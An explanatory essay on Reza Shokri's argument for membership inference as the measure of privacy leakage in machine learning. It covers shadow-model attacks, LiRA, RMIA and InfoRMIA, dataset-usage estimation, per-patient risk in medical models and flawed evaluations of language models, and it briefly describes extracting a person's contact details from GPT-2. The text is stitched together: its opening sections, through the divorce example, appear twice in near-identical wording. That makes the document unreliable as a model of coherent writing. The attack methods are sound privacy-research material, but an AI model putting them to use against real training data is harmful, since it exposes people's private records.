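# Reza Shokri's case for membership inference as the measure of privacy risk in machine learning

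## Why Shokri measures privacy by membership

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a machine-learning model's outputs or parameters, whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one particular disease, to help doctors choose a dose of medicine. An outsider has one patient's record, which includes age, weight and test results but no diagnosis. If the outsider can tell from the model's answers that this record was in the training data, they learn that the patient has the disease, even if the model never outputs any part of the record.

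A member is a record in the model's training data, and a non-member is a record from the same population that was not in the training data. Leakage is what a model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about the population they came from. A common source of leakage is overfitting, where a model does better on its training records than on new records of the same kind. Two rates describe how well a tester separates members from non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the tester calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the tester calls members. Both rates are needed, because a tester who calls every record a member scores 100% on each without telling members and non-members apart.

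Reza Shokri is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore and, according to NUS School of Computing's *A Decade of Impact* (2025), at Google Research. He treats success at membership inference as the basic measure of what a model leaks. He set out the argument with Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. The patient example comes from that paper.

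### The argument from what a model cannot help revealing

Shokri first rejects a broader definition of privacy because no useful model can satisfy it. Under this definition, an old ideal in official statistics called the Dalenius desideratum, a model would reveal nothing about a person that an observer could not have known without it. But if training uncovers a strong correlation between some visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease, anyone who knows the correlation can look at a stranger and guess something about the stranger's genome. The guess works just as well on people whose data was not used to train the model, so withholding a record would have protected nobody. The model's builder could prevent the guess only by building a model that learns nothing about the population.

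Shokri and colleagues therefore exclude such inferences from the model's leakage and count only what the model reveals about people in its training data but not about everyone else. They call a person's share of this leakage the membership risk, which the person takes on by letting their data into the training set.

Membership inference is the simplest test of what a model reveals about its training data beyond facts about the population. The tester gets a full record and must decide whether it was in the training set. Population facts don't help, because members and non-members come from the same population, so a tester who consistently does better than chance must be detecting something the model retained from its training set in particular.

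There is a further reason to start here, which the paper mostly leaves implicit. Suppose an attacker could extract a detail about a member that population facts do not give away. The attacker could then compare that detail with a candidate record and do better than chance at membership. A model that defeated every possible membership test would leave very little for any other attack on its training records to work with. (Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, makes this idea exact.)

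The weak point is the split between population and individual, which is a choice of definition. Someone whose insurer has guessed their genetic risk may not be reassured that the guess would have worked without their record. But the split gives engineers something they can act on, because removing a record or limiting its influence on the model changes only the part of the exposure that depends on that record.

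### Shadow training and the 2017 results

Membership inference is older than its application to machine learning. In 2008, geneticists showed that published frequencies of gene variants could reveal that a particular person's genome was in a pooled dataset. Shokri and colleagues could only send records to a model of unknown structure and read its predictions, with no published statistics to work from.

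Their solution was to train a second model to recognise members. That takes labelled examples, and nobody outside the company knows which records were in the target's training data. So the tester builds imitations, called shadow models (later work often calls them reference models). The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect data resembling the target's training data, and train several shadow models on samples of it, using the same algorithm or the same cloud service that produced the target.
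2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never seen. Label the first set of outputs "in" and the second "out".
3. Train an attack model on these labelled outputs, one for each class that the target can predict.
4. Send the record in question to the target, and pass the target's output to the attack model, which answers "in" or "out".

Each output is a list of probabilities, one per class. Models' predictions tend to be more confident and more accurate on records they trained on, and the attack model learns to detect that difference.

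The main experiment used shopping histories. Each record showed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the target model sorted customers into 100 styles of shopper. Shokri and colleagues trained a model on each of two cloud services of the time, Google's Prediction API and Amazon ML, using 10,000 records per model. They then tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing would be right half the time. The attack found nearly all the members. Its median precision across classes, the share of records it called members that really were, was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's in its default configuration.

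Precision depends on the proportion of members among the records tested, so it helps to convert it to a false positive rate. The attack on the Google model had an overall precision of 0.935 and a true positive rate of 0.994. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this gives a false positive rate of about 7%.

The tester needed little knowledge of the real data. Shokri and his coauthors trained shadow models on synthetic records drawn only from the overall popularity of each product, and the attack's precision was still 0.795. They also generated records by querying the target model and keeping those it classified with confidence, which took an average of 156 queries per record. Precision was then 0.896, but the attack identified only about half of the members.

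These are results about small classifiers from a decade ago, and they varied enormously with the task. On the same shopping data and the same Google service, Shokri and colleagues changed only the number of classes:

| Number of classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
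| 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

With two classes, the attack was barely better than a coin flip. It did no better on census data, where its precision was 0.503 against a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Results fell in between for a model trained on Texas hospital stays, the paper's closest match to the patient example. Precision was 0.657 overall but exceeded 0.85 for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures the model predicted, so an average can greatly understate the risk to some patients.

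Overfitting explains much of this pattern. As the table shows, the attack succeeds more often when the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data is wider. But overfitting doesn't explain all of it, because the Google model leaked more than either Amazon model while overfitting less. Its accuracy gap on the 100-class task was 34 percentage points, compared with 47 and 50 for two Amazon configurations. The attack's median precision on those two was 74% and 84%, respectively. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it retains about individual records. The number of classes matters too. A model that sorts shoppers into 100 classes has to learn finer detail than one that sorts them into two, and its longer list of probabilities gives the tester more information.

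A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The census result shows only that this attack detected no leakage in that model. A stronger test might have detected some, and later tests are much stronger.

### From an attack to a measure

In the 2017 paper, Shokri and colleagues wrote that membership inference attacks could serve as "metrics to quantify leakage from a specific model" and could also show how well a defence works. They tried this on a neural network trained on the shopping data. Returning only the most likely class, without any probabilities, cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%. Moderate regularization, a standard technique against overfitting, cut it to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. Heavier regularization cut the attack's accuracy to 53% but also reduced the model's accuracy. An engineer can use numbers like these to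 choose between defences, but couldn't do so knowing only that the model "may leak".

Shokri has since made the claim more broadly in talks. In slides titled *ML Privacy Meter* (2021), Shokri defined leakage as inference about members beyond what one can learn from the underlying distribution, and gave membership inference as the way to quantify it. In *Auditing Data Privacy for Machine Learning*, a talk at the Enigma security conference in February 2022, Shokri described membership inference attacks as "a measure to audit privacy risks" and concluded that large models "need to be considered as some type of personal data". *Tracing Data in AI*, a talk hosted in March 2025 by TrustML (2025), a research group at the University of British Columbia, presented membership inference as "the core engine" for a wider set of questions. Besides privacy, these included how much of someone's data a developer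 had used, and whether language models' synthetic text carries traces of their training data.

According to its abstract, that talk was also to cover "common misunderstandings and pitfalls". In another invited talk, *On Testing Memorization in AI*, Shokri presented membership tests alongside attempts to extract training text and tests on whole datasets, each with its own strengths and limitations. So he has broadened his position without claiming that one test is enough.

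*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) similarly calls the 2017 paper "pivotal" and membership inference "one of the standard methods" for understanding privacy in applied machine learning. This is good evidence that researchers use the test, but its popularity doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

### Harmless membership and harmful context

Knowing that a record was in a training set is often harmless. It matters for the hospital's model because everyone in the training data has the disease. Knowing that a model trained on a large scrape of the web saw a particular encyclopedia article reveals nothing sensitive about anybody. Shokri and colleagues wrote in 2017 that membership leads directly to a privacy breach only "in some cases" and otherwise indicates that information is leaking.

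That indication has practical value because an attacker can use membership tests in a more harmful attack. Attackers recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early language model, by generating a lot of text and keeping what a membership test marked as likely training data. Still, a membership score measures how detectable a record is, not how much harm its exposure would do. Two models with the same score can pose very different dangers, and somebody has to look at the data to tell which model is more dangerous.

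A deeper form of the objection comes from a paper that Shokri co-wrote, *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the context in which people shared it. For example, a man may tell a crisis counsellor something that the counsellor must not repeat to his employer.

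In Brown and colleagues' central example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie in another message. Suppose a developer deletes every message Alice ever wrote and then trains a language model on the rest. A membership test will correctly show that none of Alice's messages was in the training data, yet the model may have learned about the divorce from Bob's messages. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob would still leave Bob's message to Charlie. Brown and colleagues made this argument about data sanitization (stripping private details out of text) and differential privacy, but it applies equally to any test that takes the single record as its unit. They write that "data protection is not equivalent to privacy protection", and recommend training language models only on text that was meant for the public.

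The same paper nonetheless describes membership inference as a tool for analysing privacy risk, and I see no contradiction in that.

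## Why Shokri measures privacy by membership

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a machine-learning model's outputs or parameters, whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to help doctors choose drug doses, using only the records of patients with one particular disease. An outsider has a copy of one patient's record, which lists age, weight and test results but no diagnosis. If the outsider can tell from the model's outputs that this record was in the training data, they learn that the patient has the disease, even if the model never outputs any part of the record.

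Members are the records in a model's training data, and non-members are other records from the same population. Leakage is what the model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about that population. A common source of leakage is overfitting, which means that the model does better on members than on non-members. Two rates describe how well a tester separates the two groups. The true positive rate is the share of members the tester correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the tester wrongly calls members. Both rates are needed because a tester who calls every record a member scores 100% on each without telling the groups apart.

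Reza Shokri is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore and, according to NUS School of Computing's *A Decade of Impact* (2025), at Google Research. He treats success at membership inference as the basic measure of what a model leaks. He set out the argument with Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. The patient example comes from that paper.

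### The argument from what a model cannot help revealing

Shokri first rejects a broader definition of privacy. The Dalenius desideratum, an old ideal in official statistics, requires that a model reveal nothing about a person that an observer could not have known without it. No useful model can meet that standard. Suppose training uncovers a strong correlation between some visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone who knows the correlation can then look at a stranger and guess whether they have the predisposition. The guess works just as well on people whose data was not used in training, so withholding a record would have protected nobody. The model's builder could prevent the guess only by building a model that learns nothing about the population.

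Shokri and colleagues therefore exclude such inferences from the model's leakage and count only what it reveals about the people in its training data and not about everyone else. They call a person's share of this leakage the membership risk, the risk the person takes on by letting their data into the training set.

Membership inference is the simplest test of what a model reveals about its training data beyond facts about the population. The tester gets a whole record and has to decide whether it was in the training set. Population facts don't help, because members and non-members come from the same population. A tester who consistently does better than random guessing must therefore be detecting something the model retained from its training set in particular.

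There is a further reason to start here, which the paper mostly leaves implicit. Suppose an attacker could extract a detail about a member that population facts do not give away. The attacker could then compare that detail with a candidate record and do better than chance at membership. A model that defeated every possible membership test would leave very little for any other attack on its training records to work with. (Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, makes this idea exact.)

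The weak point is the split between population and individual, which is a choice of definition. Someone whose insurer has guessed their genetic risk may take little comfort in knowing that the guess would have worked without that person's record. But the split gives engineers something they can act on, because removing a record or limiting its influence on the model changes only the part of the exposure that depends on that record.

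### Shadow training and the 2017 results

Membership inference predates its application to machine learning. In 2008, geneticists showed that published frequencies of gene variants could reveal the presence of one person's genome in a pooled dataset. Shokri and colleagues had no such statistics and could only send records to a model of unknown structure and read its predictions.

Their solution was to train a second model to recognise members. That takes labelled examples, and an outsider does not know which records were in the target's training data. So the tester builds imitations, called shadow models (later work often calls them reference models). The procedure runs as follows:

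1. Collect data resembling the target's training data, and train several shadow models on samples of it, using the same algorithm or the same cloud service that produced the target.
2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never seen. Label the outputs on training records "in" and the outputs on unseen records "out".
3. Train an attack model on these labelled outputs, one for each class that the target can predict.
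4. Send the record in question to the target, and pass the target's output to the attack model, which answers "in" or "out".

The output in each case is a list of probabilities, one per class. Models tend to be more confident, and more often right, on records they were trained on, and the attack model learns to recognize that difference.

The main experiment used shopping histories that showed which of 600 products each customer had bought, and the target model sorted customers into 100 styles of shopper. Shokri and colleagues had Google's Prediction API and Amazon ML, two cloud services of the time, each train a model on 10,000 of these records. They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. Precision is the share of records called members that really were members. The median precision across classes was 94% on Google's service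 and 74% on Amazon's in its default configuration. The attack also found nearly all the members.

Precision depends on the proportion of members among the records tested, so it helps to convert it to a false positive rate. For the Google model, overall precision was 0.935 and the true positive rate was 0.994. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the false positive rate was therefore about 7%.

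The tester did not need much knowledge of the real data. When Shokri and his colleagues trained shadow models on synthetic records generated only from the overall popularity of each product, the attack's precision was still 0.795. They also generated records by querying the target model and keeping those it classified with confidence, which took an average of 156 queries per record. Precision was then 0.896, but the attack identified only about half of the members.

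These are results about small classifiers from a decade ago, and they varied enormously with the task. On the same shopping data and the same Google service, Shokri and colleagues changed only the number of classes:

| Number of classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
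| 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

With two classes, the attack was barely better than random guessing. It did no better against a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, where its precision was 0.503. Against a model trained on Texas hospital stays, the paper's closest match to the patient example, overall precision fell in between, at 0.657. But it exceeded 0.85 for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures that the model predicted, so some patients can be much more exposed than the average shows.

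Overfitting explains much of this pattern. In the table, the attack's success rises as the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data widens. But overfitting cannot explain all of it, because the Google model leaked more than either Amazon model while overfitting less. Its accuracy gap on the 100-class task was 34 percentage points. Two Amazon configurations had gaps of 47 and 50 points, and the attack's median precision on them was 74% and 84%. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it retains about individual records. The number of classes matters too, because a model that separates 100 kinds of shopper has to learn finer detail than one that separates two, and its longer list of probabilities gives the tester more information.

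A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. The census result shows only that this attack failed on that model, and researchers have since built much stronger tests.

### From an attack to a measure

In the 2017 paper, Shokri and colleagues already proposed that such attacks could serve as "metrics to quantify leakage from a specific model" and could show how well a defence works. They tested several defences this way on a neural network trained on the shopping data. Returning only the most likely class, without any probabilities, cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%. Moderate regularization, a standard technique against overfitting, cut it to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. Stronger regularization cut the attack's accuracy to 53% but also lowered the model's accuracy. Engineers can use measurements like these to choose between defences.

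Shokri has since put the claim more broadly in talks. Slides titled *ML Privacy Meter* (2021) define leakage as inference about members beyond what one can learn from the underlying distribution, and use membership inference to quantify it. At the Enigma security conference in February 2022, in *Auditing Data Privacy for Machine Learning*, Shokri described the attacks as "a measure to audit privacy risks" and concluded that large models "need to be considered as some type of personal data". In March 2025, in the talk *Tracing Data in AI* at an event of TrustML (2025), a research cluster at the University of British Columbia, Shokri described membership inference as "the core engine" for a wider set of questions, including privacy, how much of someone's data a developer had used, and whether synthetic text from language models carries traces of their training data.

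The abstract of that talk also listed "common misunderstandings and pitfalls" as a topic. In another invited talk, *On Testing Memorization in AI*, Shokri placed membership tests alongside training data extraction and tests on whole datasets, each with strengths and limitations. His position has broadened, but he does not claim that one test is enough.

*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) also calls the 2017 paper "pivotal" and membership inference "one of the standard methods" for understanding privacy in applied machine learning. This is good evidence that researchers use the test, but a popular method can still measure the wrong thing.

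### Harmless membership and harmful context

Knowing that a record was in a training set is often harmless. It matters for the hospital's model because everyone in the training data has the disease. An encyclopedia article's presence in a large scrape of the web reveals nothing sensitive about anybody. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues wrote only that membership can lead directly to a privacy breach "in some cases", and otherwise treated it as a sign that information is leaking. A membership score measures how detectable a record is, not how much harm its exposure would do. Two models with the same score can therefore pose very different dangers, and somebody has to look at the data to tell which is more dangerous.

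*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022), which Shokri co-wrote, raises a deeper form of the objection. It starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the context in which people shared it. For example, a man may tell a crisis counsellor something that would violate his privacy if the counsellor repeated it to the man's employer.

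In Brown and colleagues' central example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob messages Charlie the news. Suppose a developer deletes every message Alice ever wrote and then trains a language model on the rest. A perfect membership test would find none of Alice's messages in the training data, yet the model may have learned about the divorce from Bob's message to Charlie. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob would not help, since that message would remain. Brown and colleagues aimed this argument at data sanitization (stripping private details out of text) and differential privacy, but it applies equally to any test that checks for individual records. They write that "data protection is not equivalent to privacy protection" and recommend training language models only on text that people meant for the public.

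The same paper still describes membership inference as a tool for analysing risk, and it explains why membership can matter even when revealing it is harmless in itself. An attacker can generate a lot of text with a language model and use a membership test to pick out what probably came from the training data. Researchers used this method to recover a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early language model.

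Niloofar Mireshghallah, who also co-wrote the paper, has since widened the objection. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) list privacy harms that don't depend on training records. An agent can hand over the contents of a database, a model can work out where somebody took a photo, and a research assistant can find the name of a person's cat, which is a common answer to password-recovery questions. They surveyed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorization of training data or protecting chats from direct leakage. That figure combines two topics, so it does not show that memorization alone dominated the research, but the kinds of harm in these examples together accounted for less than 8% of the papers.

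A membership test would not detect any of those harms. Shokri's definition of leakage is about training data and excludes them, so they count against membership as a measure of privacy in general, but much less as a measure of what training exposes. Alice's divorce is harder to dismiss because that harm does come from the training data.

### Is one exact record the right unit?

Shokri has conceded part of this point and tried to repair it. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, observe that a conventional test looks only for exact matches. Flip a training photo left to right and it becomes, by definition, a non-member, although it shows the same face. When they tested image classifiers with flipped photos, a standard score of the test's power fell by 20%. (The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member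 does, so 50% is a coin flip.)

Their alternative asks whether any training record lies within a chosen range. The auditor sets the range by picking a centre, a measure of distance and a radius. It might cover every photo of one person, or every sentence that differs from a given sentence by at most eight words. In the inference game, a challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester a range that contains a training record or one that doesn't. The tester has to say which it is. The true positive rate becomes the share of ranges with a training record that the tester correctly identifies, and the false positive rate becomes the share of ranges without one that the tester gets wrong.

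To play this game, the tester samples records from the range and scores each with an existing membership test. The tester then discards the highest scores if the records are synthetic, or the lowest if they are real, and averages the rest. The highest score alone would be misleading, because the sample will rarely include the actual training record and odd-looking synthetic records can score high by accident.

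The range method improved AUC modestly, by 0.9 to 5.4 percentage points over scoring the centre of the range alone, across four datasets and two underlying tests. The largest gains were on photos of celebrities. Tao and Shokri present this as a proof of concept in a deliberately hard setting, where each range held a single training record away from its centre. The more serious limitation is that somebody has to choose the distance. That is easy enough for photos of one person, but for Alice's divorce it would mean specifying every sentence from which a reader could work out that she is divorcing, and Brown and colleagues think nobody can do that.

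Similar records can also make a positive result misleading. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard audits confuse the presence of one exact record with exposure to a broader family of similar content. A positive result is then poor evidence that a developer used a particular person's copy. This matters less in a privacy audit, where a near copy of somebody's medical note is about as bad as the original, than in a licensing dispute, where the case may depend on whose copy was used.

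Disputes of that sort usually concern whole collections, and there the useful question is how much of a collection went into training. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, a paper from Shokri's group, show that simply counting the records that a membership test flags gives a biased answer. Take a collection of 1,000 records of which a developer used 500, and a test with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. The test flags 300 members and 50 non-members, which suggests that the developer used 35% of the collection. The correction uses the known error rates:

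estimated share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In this example, the result is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 50%, which is correct. The tester estimates the error rates using reference models trained on random halves of the collection.

With 42 reference models, the corrected estimate was off by an average of 1 to 7 percentage points at the worst-case share across six combinations of image data and model, compared with 4 to 29 points for raw counting. Tong and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on varying portions of 50 books published in 2023. The estimate's worst error was 17 points, half that of raw counting, but it occurred when none of the books were in the training data, so an author who relied on the estimate could falsely accuse a developer of using them.

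The method also assumes that the tester knows how the developer trained the model and can train similar ones, which is hard for an author facing a large company. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) report reliable estimates on large image generators without reference models, using synthetic records as the non-members. Tong and colleagues leave open whether data that resembles a copyrighted work but was not used in training should count as a member.

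## How the test works and when its result can be trusted

A true positive rate comes from an experiment, and the same model can produce very different rates in different experiments. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, describe the experiment as a game between a tester and a challenger who trains the models. Shokri was a co-author. The game runs as follows:

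1. The challenger draws a record from the population.
2. The challenger prepares an "in" world, where a model trained on that record, and an "out" world, where a model trained without it.
3. A coin flip decides which world the tester enters. The tester gets the record and that world's model.
4. The tester guesses "in" or "out".
5. They repeat the game many times and calculate the tester's true and false positive rates.

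A more cautious tester wrongly labels fewer records as members but misses more of the real ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every level of caution gives a curve, and Ye and colleagues define leakage as this curve. AUC is the area under it.

### What stays fixed between rounds

If the challenger uses a new model and a new record in every round, the test measures the training method's average exposure of records and gives little information about any one patient. The challenger can measure one patient's exposure by using that patient's record in every round and redrawing the rest of the data.

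Ye and colleagues match each version of the game to a rule for guessing. All the rules use the model's loss on the record, a number that is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The tester calls the record a member if its loss is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester picks a tolerable false positive rate, say 10%, and finds the value that only 10% of losses in the "out" world fall below. The rules differ in which losses the tester collects:

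| What stays fixed | What the result measures | What the threshold depends on | Losses that set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average leakage of the training method | The record's label (Attack S) | Population records with that label, on many shadow models |
| The model | Average leakage of that model | The model (Attack P) | Population records, on the target model |
| The record | Leakage about that record, averaged over the other training data | The record (Attack R) | That record, on reference models trained without it |
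| The record and the other data | Leakage about that record from that dataset | The record and the model (Attack D) | That record, on models trained to imitate the target |

Attack S is a version of the 2017 shadow-model attack. The game in the last row becomes an audit of differential privacy when the record and dataset are worst-case.

The choice of threshold matters when a patient has very unusual test results. Suppose models trained without her record have a loss of about 3 on it, and a model trained with it has a loss of 1. Most other patients' records have losses near 0.2 whether or not the model trained on them. A threshold based on the whole population would be below 0.2, so the tester would miss her, but one based on her own record's losses would be near 3 and would catch her.

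Ye and colleagues measured the difference on shopping histories, at a false positive rate of about 5%. Attacks S and P each identified 6.6% of 500 training records, Attack D identified 18.0% and Attack R identified 20.4%. They also ran an idealized attack in which the tester knows every training record except the one in question and trains reference models on exactly those records. It identified 81.6%. An auditor inside the company can run that attack, but an outsider normally can't, so an outsider's results may greatly understate the leakage.

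All these rates also depend on the population data used to build and evaluate the test, which Ye and colleagues require to resemble the training data. If every member were red and every non-member blue, a tester could score perfectly by looking at the colour, even if the model had leaked nothing.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Even in a fair game, an attack's average accuracy can hide how much it reveals about some people. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first reveals with certainty whether each user in that 0.1% was in the training data, while the second is practically useless.

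They found a similar problem in a real attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The attack labelled a photo a member if the model's loss on it was low, and its accuracy was 60%. But that accuracy came from recognising non-members. Of the 1% of photos the attack was most confident were members, only 48% were.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. When members are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct identifications. Suppose an attacker has a million pieces of text generated by a language model, of which 1,000 come from its training data. A test with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% correctly flags 500 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags about 50,000 others. Cutting the false positive rate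 to 0.01% reduces the false alarms to about 100.

Most earlier attacks did badly by this measure. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and tests which group the target model resembles more. It identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

### Patients whom the average hides

Pooling everyone's records hides who is at risk, even when the false positive rate is low. Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured the risk to individual patients in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency-department records. Each model was trained on a random half of the patients, so about 100 of the 200 were trained on any given record. The researchers calculated an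 AUC for each record by comparing those models' confidence on it with the other models' confidence. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records.

The pooled results were close to random guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, some with nearly perfect scores. Those scores are hard to explain by chance, because with 100 models in each group, the standard error of a 50% AUC is only about 4 percentage points. Knolle and colleagues found that pooled results missed these patients even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and they recommend that audits report risk for each person.

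In its announcement of the study, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the Technical University of Munich describes linking some patients to models with "near‑100 percent certainty". That fits AUC scores close to 100%, but not the 95% that Knolle and colleagues use as their cut-off for near-perfect success. If the confidence scores of the two groups form equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 95% means a true positive rate of only 50% at a false positive rate of 1%, though that is still a serious exposure for a cancer patient.

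More capable models exposed more people. On a set of skin photos, no image reached the 95% cut-off with the smallest model. With three more powerful set-ups, the share rose to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 10. Knolle and colleagues attribute this to model capacity, but the last jump came from giving the same type of network larger images, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation. (The photos had no patient identifiers, so each counted as a separate patient.)

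The risk also varied between groups. Records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were 126% more common among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records than in the whole dataset. Black patients' records were 31% more common. In the mammography data, findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as overall, although the models had learned only to predict breast density. Small groups tended to be overrepresented, as one would expect if models memorise unusual cases.

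### RMIA and InfoRMIA

Training hundreds of reference models is too expensive for most audits. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a test called RMIA that works with as few as one. It first asks how much more probable the record is under the target model than under models in general:

ratio = probability under the target model / average probability under reference models

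For a classifier, the test uses the probability the model gives to the record's correct label. If the target model gives that label 0.8 and the reference models average 0.4, the ratio is 2.0. Dividing by the reference models' average adjusts for some records being easy for any model.

But a ratio of 2.0 might be common for this target model even among records it never saw. So the tester also computes the ratio for a sample of population records, and the score is the share of them with a lower ratio than the tested record. Suppose five population records have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.5. A tested record with a ratio of 2.0 is higher than four of them, so it scores 4/5. A stricter tester can require its ratio to be higher by some factor. With a factor of 2, its ratio must be at least double the population record's, which is true only for 0.9 and 1.0, so it scores 2/5.

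The tester calls the record a member if its score reaches a cut-off. In the simple version, without the extra factor, a cut-off of 0.8 should give a false positive rate of about 20%. A useful test needs a higher cut-off and many more than five population records. In one experiment, the AUC with 2,500 population records, a tenth of the training set's size, was within a percentage point of the AUC with 25,000.

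Strictly, half the reference models should be trained on the record being tested, which would mean training new models for every record. A version of RMIA that needs less computation uses only models that were not trained on the record and adjusts the average upwards to compensate.

RMIA's main advantage is that it needs less computation. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, its AUC with one reference model was 87%, against 69% for LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA identified 2.1% of members and LiRA identified 0.5%. With 254 reference models, half of them trained on the record, the two performed almost equally. LiRA had a slightly higher AUC, 91.5% to 91.0%, and RMIA identified slightly more members at that false positive rate, 11.4% to 10.9%.

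In *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, Tao and Shokri (2025) change how RMIA combines the ratios. RMIA counts wins, so in the example above a record at 2.4 would score 4/5, the same as one at 2.0. InfoRMIA takes the logarithm of the record's ratio and subtracts a weighted average of the logarithms for the population records. With equal weights and logarithms to base 2, the record at 2.0 scores 0.69 and the one at 2.4 scores 0.95. The finer scale lets a tester set a strict threshold without a huge population sample.

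Tao and Shokri compared the two methods using four reference models:

| Training data | Population records | AUC, RMIA | AUC, InfoRMIA | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, RMIA | Members caught at 0.1% false positives, InfoRMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1,000 | 87.7% | 87.8% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 10,000 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Shopping histories | 10,000 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 0% | 0.3% |

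With a tenth as many population records, InfoRMIA's results stayed the same, while RMIA's AUC fell by one to two points.

The gains are largest at the low false positive rate, but the zeros for RMIA should be interpreted cautiously. A score based on counting can leave many records tied at the top, and a strict threshold then excludes them all. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported that RMIA caught 2.9% of members on CIFAR-10 at an even lower false positive rate, also with four reference models, though they trained their models differently. The size of the improvement therefore probably depends on the set-up.

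### The dispute over language models

Knolle and colleagues also tried RMIA on two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model as the only reference. The AUCs were 61% and 65%. But the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the test may have partly detected differences between hospitals. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a real attacker would face such differences too.

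The same problem has undermined much of the work on large language models, which cost too much to train repeatedly for an inference game. Many researchers instead took a released model and guessed what it had trained on, treating text from before its training cutoff as members and newer text from the same source as non-members. Attacks tested this way reached AUCs of up to 80%. But the two groups also differed in date and often in topic, which breaks the rule that members and non-members should come from similar distributions.

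Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of these attacks, tested how much the difference mattered. They trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members by the words in each text alone, without using the language model. Across six datasets used in more than ten papers, it often did better than the published attacks. A high score on those datasets is therefore not evidence that a model memorised anything. These results don't mean that the attacks fail, because a fair comparison might still find a signal.

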